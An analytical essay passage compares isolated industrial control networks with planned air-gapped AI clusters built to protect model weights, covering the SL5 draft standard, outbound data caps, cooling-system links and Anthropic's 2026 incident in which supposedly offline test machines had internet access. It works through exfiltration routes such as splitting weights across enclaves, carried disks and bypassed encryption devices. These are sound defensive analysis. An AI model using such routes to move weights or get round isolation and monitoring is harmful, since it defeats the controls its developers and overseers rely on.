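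Testing gives different results from reviewing documents. In 2023 Dragos found default passwords in 43% of its penetration tests but in only 4% of its architecture reviews, which rely more on drawings and interviews. The customers weren't the same, so the gap may overstate the difference between the methods, but it fits the company's explanation that owners often don't know the default passwords are there. A test also can't detect a modem installed after it, so testing has to continue for as long as the plant operates.

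ISA/IEC 62443-1-1, which sets out the concepts of the main international standard for control-system security, plots security level against time to show why evaluation should be repeated. Without periodic evaluation, the level falls after the initial effort as new threats appear and the system changes. With periodic evaluation, the owner finds the loss and restores the level each time, so the curve has a sawtooth shape.

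The curve illustrates an idea and contains no data, so it can't be used to estimate how fast security falls or how often a plant needs an evaluation. It also makes evaluation look more reliable than it is. If a plant loses 10 points of security between evaluations and each evaluation restores only 9, the plant is 20 points down after 20 rounds, and nobody may notice, because every evaluation ended with an improvement. The hand-washing study suggests that the evaluators' effort may also fade. And repeating an evaluation won't find a link that its method can't detect.

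In its 2026 principles for secure connectivity in OT, NCSC accepts, as Byres does, that plants will have connections. The eight principles are to balance the risks and opportunities of connecting, limit exposure, route links through a few standard points, use secure protocols, harden the boundary, limit the damage from a compromise, log and monitor every link, and prepare a plan for isolating the plant. An isolation plan keeps some of the benefit of an air gap, because the owner can cut the links during an attack and still use them the rest of the time. But the ability to isolate the plant also decays easily, because each new service that relies on an outside link makes disconnection harder. The owner can find out how much harder only by rehearsing the disconnection.

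### Networks that have stayed apart

A single network that stayed isolated for its whole working life would disprove the claim that every isolated network ends up connected. Byres himself acknowledges that reactor controls may be an exception. A regulator inspects US reactor operators, and few waterworks or factories face comparable inspections.

Military networks are the best-known long-lived case. The US armed forces have kept their classified networks separate from the public internet for decades, through many generations of equipment and staff and despite constant demand to share information. The military never decided to join the two, but data has crossed between them on removable media, which required no new cable and which the designers had not intended as a path. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, disclosed in 2010 that an infected flash drive plugged into a military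 laptop in the Middle East in 2008 had put malicious software onto classified networks. Manning's CD carried data in the opposite direction.

The military spends heavily to keep its classified networks isolated. People who need both classified and unclassified networks commonly have two computers on their desks. The classified one needs its own lines or encryption equipment, a guarded room, vetted administrators and rules for every disk that enters or leaves. A town can't easily justify that expense for its pumps the way a government can for war plans.

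Even this example isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't inspect classified networks. They hear about breaches that somebody discloses, but there is no public count of the links that inspectors have found and removed. The military's network may have stayed isolated apart from a few disks, or its inspectors may be finding forgotten modems every year and quickly removing them.

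## Isolated AI clusters under the same pressures

Security staff from several AI developers have helped draft a standard that would keep a company's most valuable computers as separate from the internet as a military network. These computers form a cluster, thousands of specialised chips called accelerators that work together to train or run an AI model. An owner would isolate a cluster mainly to prevent theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Isolation also makes it harder to sabotage a model, for example by corrupting its training data or code so that nobody can trust the result.

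An outward-pointing data diode is one of the safest links at a waterworks, which mainly has to keep commands out. At an AI cluster, the same diode would give a thief a reliable way to send out the model's weights. Reversing the diode would stop the thief but still let in corrupted data.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft for a non-profit task force, gives the most detailed design for such a cluster. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. The level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

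The intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research. Isolation is practical for such a company because its best models would be worth more for internal research than as products, and selling access to a model over the internet requires keeping a path open to customers.

Under the draft, the outer network, where staff do research, has no external connections. It contains weight enclaves, smaller networks that hold the weights and only the systems that need direct access to them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. All the equipment is in shielded rooms where wireless devices are prohibited.

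The cluster still needs data and software, so the draft allows several paths for bringing them in. Each path is subject to at least one of the pressures that weaken isolation in plants.

| Path | Conditions in the draft | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data, such as training text | Screening in a separate staging area, with human review of suspicious items | Reviewers who rarely confirm an attack relax |
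| Code entering an enclave | Testing and a cryptographic signature, with no interactive coding | Emergency workarounds when a training run stalls |
| Results leaving an enclave | A hardware cap on the data rate | Demand for more data outside the enclave |
| Links between sites and remote offices | Two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers | Outages, and growth in the number of sites |
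| Encrypted disks carried between enclaves | Physical safeguards, for transfers too large for the cap | Routine handling and staff turnover |

Screening takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the staging area receives 100,000 files a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. At three minutes a file, reviewing those 1,000 files would take 50 staff hours a day. The draft allows staff to review only a sample, and a manager under pressure could keep shrinking the sample. Thiergart and colleagues concede that existing detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Staff would therefore miss many attacks, and a year in which they found none would be weak evidence that the screening works.

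The rule on code is hardest to keep when something breaks. In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that one failed machine can halt a training run that takes several weeks. If 20,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, a stalled run wastes $40,000 an hour. The engineer on duty can't open an interactive session in the enclave to look for the fault, and has to write a fix, test it and have it signed. After a few such failures, someone may propose a signed diagnostic program that runs whatever command it receives. Every signature check would still pass, but the program would defeat the rule, much as the "Permit Any" rule defeated the firewall at the oil and gas site.

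*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report on protecting research methods, rules out exceptions at its highest security level, even when systems are down. A developer is more likely to keep to that rule if its managers decide in advance how much lost computing time they will accept, so that the engineer on duty doesn't have to decide during an outage.

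Links between sites can fail too. If each encryption device works 99.9% of the time, a link that needs two is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours for a link that needs one. A technician could restore service by running a cable around the broken device. The other device would still encrypt the traffic, so nobody would notice the missing layer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups for devices that block all traffic when they fail. Spare devices on site would remove much of the temptation to bypass a broken one.

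The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so training one model across two sites might mean carrying disks between them every day. If each site sends one disk a day, staff make 730 deliveries a year. Even if each delivery has a 99.9% chance of being handled properly, the chance of a year without a lapse is about 48%.

### What a cap on outgoing data can do

The hardware cap relies on weights being much larger than anything that needs to leave the enclave. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 megabit a second, copying it out takes about 185 days, which gives the owner time to notice even if the intruder has defeated every other control.

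An unrecorded link running at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary office cable, would carry the same weights out in under five hours. The cap limits only the traffic that passes through it, so it doesn't replace an accurate inventory of connections. The draft keeps NIST's general requirement to test, at intervals the owner chooses, whether data can get out. A test that sends data only through the approved exit would confirm that the cap works but would not detect the unrecorded link.

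The owner also has to choose the cap, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set thresholds. If 10,000 copies of a model do research in the enclave, and each writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second at about four bytes a token, sending out everything they write takes 16 megabits a second. A cap that high would let the weights out in less than 12 days.

The draft suggests sending less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. That works until a result looks wrong and researchers want to see the reasoning. They may then ask for a higher cap, and each increase can become a precedent for the next. Five doublings of the cap would cut the 185 days to less than six.

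If ten enclaves hold the same weights, an intruder who controls all of them could take a tenth of the file from each. With each enclave capped at 1 megabit a second, stealing the whole file would take about 18 days. A company that opens an enclave at a new site therefore weakens the protection at the old ones, unless it lowers the cap at each.

The cap does little to protect research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these are often compact and can leak through slow channels, including conversation. At the capped rate of 1 megabit a second, a 1-megabyte file of code takes eight seconds to transfer. The cap also doesn't apply to disks. Someone who carries a 2-terabyte disk out in an hour moves data at about 4.4 gigabits a second, more than 4,000 times the cap.

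### Power and cooling

A cluster depends on pumps, chillers and electrical switchgear, whose control networks resemble those in a waterworks. The Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) reports that genuine physical air gaps are rare outside high-security settings such as the military. Many data-centre operators still try to keep power and cooling controls separate from IT, but staff often move data between them by USB stick, software interface or remote-access portal.

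Live exchange is less common because it keeps ports open continuously. But operators want live readings to find spare power and cooling for AI equipment, and the Uptime Institute considers strict separation no longer justifiable for many of them. It also expects most operators to keep opposing live exchange until its security problems are solved. Both views are one analyst's judgement about data centres in general, without survey figures. Clusters built to protect model weights may well be stricter.

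A pilot reported in March 2026 shows what operators can gain by letting AI software control their cooling. It involved the cloud company CoreWeave, the chipmaker Nvidia, the data-centre company Applied Digital and Phaidra, which makes the software. The software sends extra coolant to the chips before they overheat, and the pilot reportedly had 75–80% fewer temperature spikes. The software responds in less than ten seconds, while the cooling unit takes three to five minutes on its own. Fewer spikes mean less damage, and chips have to slow down less often. If the software fails, the cooling unit goes back to controlling itself.

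The Uptime Institute thinks this probably needs a continuous two-way connection between the power equipment on the chip racks and the cooling unit's controller. The software changes the controller's set points, so it probably connects to the control network too. Data also goes one way to a cloud service, and there are plans to connect the systems that manage electrical power and the building.

In an isolated cluster, this two-way link would be harmless if the racks, cooling controls and software were all inside the protected network. But if the cooling supplier keeps a remote connection for maintenance, an intruder could enter through the cooling system and might reach the computers. The cluster's security team may not know that the connection exists if the building's owner signed the cooling contract.

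The institute recommends one-way gateways, which suit monitoring. A diode can safely send pump temperatures out of the cooling network as long as nothing joins that network to the machines that hold the weights. The pilot probably needs a link that would break that condition, and its control loop couldn't run through a diode anyway.

Published guidance for AI clusters doesn't yet settle how to handle power and cooling systems. Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling controls to a separate project. Thiergart and colleagues list the separation of shared power and cooling between sites as an open question, but their draft requires any system with a network path to protected information to be inside the shielded area. Read strictly, that would bring connected cooling controls inside too and rule out a supplier's remote login.

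### Reports from the chips

The servers also produce telemetry. Each has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it reports temperature, power draw and fan speed, and can also install firmware and control how the server starts. A hardware supplier might ask for the readings to support a guarantee, as a turbine manufacturer does. The owner should copy the readings to another machine and share them from there, because a direct connection would give the supplier a route to a device that can change the server.

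Governments may want reports too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, December 2026) lists a Chip Security bill among the laws that Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, was asking for. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Before sealing a cluster, an owner would need to check whether a law, export licence or purchase contract already imposes such a requirement.

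One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The messages are tiny, but they have to travel in both directions, which rules out a data diode. An inspector who visits the cluster and checks serial numbers could provide similar assurance without a permanent link.

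### Test machines that were online

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that test machines it had described as offline had internet access. Irregular, an outside partner, ran the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection. The machines held no model weights and had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

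Anthropic found the connection by searching the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a problem with one of its own test environments. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a test had reached outside systems. The earliest was in April.

A complaint of lost isolation can have four histories, and this case best fits the one in which the isolation existed only in the drawings. The instructions for each test said there was no internet access, but the installed network had it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and cited time pressures, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone sealed the machines and later opened a link.

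It is also possible, but unlikely, that somebody approved internet access and Anthropic kept calling the machines offline. Irregular says internet access can make tests more realistic, which would be a reason to approve it, but Anthropic says neither company knew the machines had it.

The connection may have been open before April, which is the date of the first use Anthropic had found by July. In September the company added a fourth case, from January 2026, with the same partner and the same kind of error. OpenAI has also reported that Irregular told it about a test on a machine with unintended internet access, and Google confirmed that a test run by Irregular in May reached systems at three companies. When a contractor sets up similar environments for several customers, one mistake can affect all of them.

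Reading records is a slow way to find an open connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of such records. A random 1% of the 141,006 records would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs. Before a test, each machine could try to contact a known outside server. This would take seconds, and an answer would show that the machine was online.

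Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every test, and it has built a monitor that detects unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also warns against relying only on written instructions and safeguards built into the model. It tells organisations to practise emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can cut off the system under test.

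### How fast a cluster changes

Published counts of network changes in AI clusters are hard to find. The closest figure comes from Guo and Tomlinson, who report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. The plant in the earlier example opens 10 temporary connections a year, or 200 in 20 years. A cluster with one failure a day needs 200 repairs in less than seven months, and a cluster with one failure an hour needs 200 in just over eight days.

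A typical repair is much less likely to affect isolation than a temporary connection, because a technician who swaps one chip for an identical one needs no outside link. If one repair in 10,000 leaves an unplanned path, a cluster with one failure a day has about a 4% chance of gaining at least one such path in a year, and a cluster with one failure an hour has about a 58% chance. The one-in-10,000 rate is a guess, which an owner could replace with a measured rate by checking the boundary after a few thousand repairs.

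Frequent change can help when administrators regularly rebuild machines from a central template, because each rebuild removes stray settings on individual machines. In a plant, those settings might survive for a decade. But a mistake in the template spreads to every machine, and rebuilding the software doesn't remove physical connections such as an extra cable.

Anthropic's account of its own systems suggests that growth matters more than repairs. In early April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its newest model would attract well-resourced attackers, it was using many more autonomous AI agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, retired old configurations, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

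Administrators can still add exceptions and leave them in place, as happens with a plant's firewall. The company's efforts also did not cover tests run by outside partners, where the open connection was found in July.

### Schedule pressure and Anthropic's delay

The strongest evidence that schedules don't always take priority comes from the same company. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident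 had prompted the delay.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic also told potential investors that safeguards against model theft may slow its progress against competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused some training for several weeks earlier in the year and OpenAI had paused some for two, but both did so after incidents.

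This shows that a chief executive can put security ahead of a schedule. It is weaker evidence about the decisions that usually erode isolation, which lower-level staff make in a hurry. Anthropic decided on the delay before the training run started, when a delay was least disruptive, and continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time. A shift manager whose run has stalled in its third week can't make up the time in the same way.

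The delay also suggests that security had fallen behind the original schedule, since Amodei said the next models needed a higher standard than the company had at the time. He has said the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. That decision will be harder than the one in November, because the new model will already be six weeks late and rivals may have released theirs.

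Managers can also make security less dependent on a single decision. During the spring effort, Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. After an emergency, a plant could similarly keep the project open until someone has closed the supplier's access.

### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

A cluster's computers have a shorter working life than a plant's control equipment. If a generation of accelerators lasts four years and 10% of staff leave each year, about two-thirds of the people who installed it will still be there when the next one arrives. Staff should therefore be less likely to forget why the network was isolated. But the building, the cooling system and the lines between sites may last for several generations of chips, so staff could forget a link in one of those, as they could in a waterworks.

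Clusters also have much larger budgets, though their attackers would too. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 accelerators cost about $350 million a year to run. Round-the-clock monitoring by five people, at $200,000 each, would add about 0.3%, so the expense of monitoring, one of the main objections to isolating a town's pumps, would not be an obstacle here. Shielded buildings, escorts and background checks cost far more, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

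Logging is better in AI clusters. Guo and Tomlinson expect AI data centres to log more than other large computing centres, and they argue that audits of a system at a single moment don't suit one that changes so fast. Anthropic took about a day to search its records and find incidents going back to April, but those records had existed for months before anyone searched them. Computer logs also wouldn't show a modem in a chiller.

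Finally, isolated AI clusters have no long operating record to study. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A developer that prepares a cluster years before sealing it will have to find and remove every connection that staff have come to rely on in the meantime.
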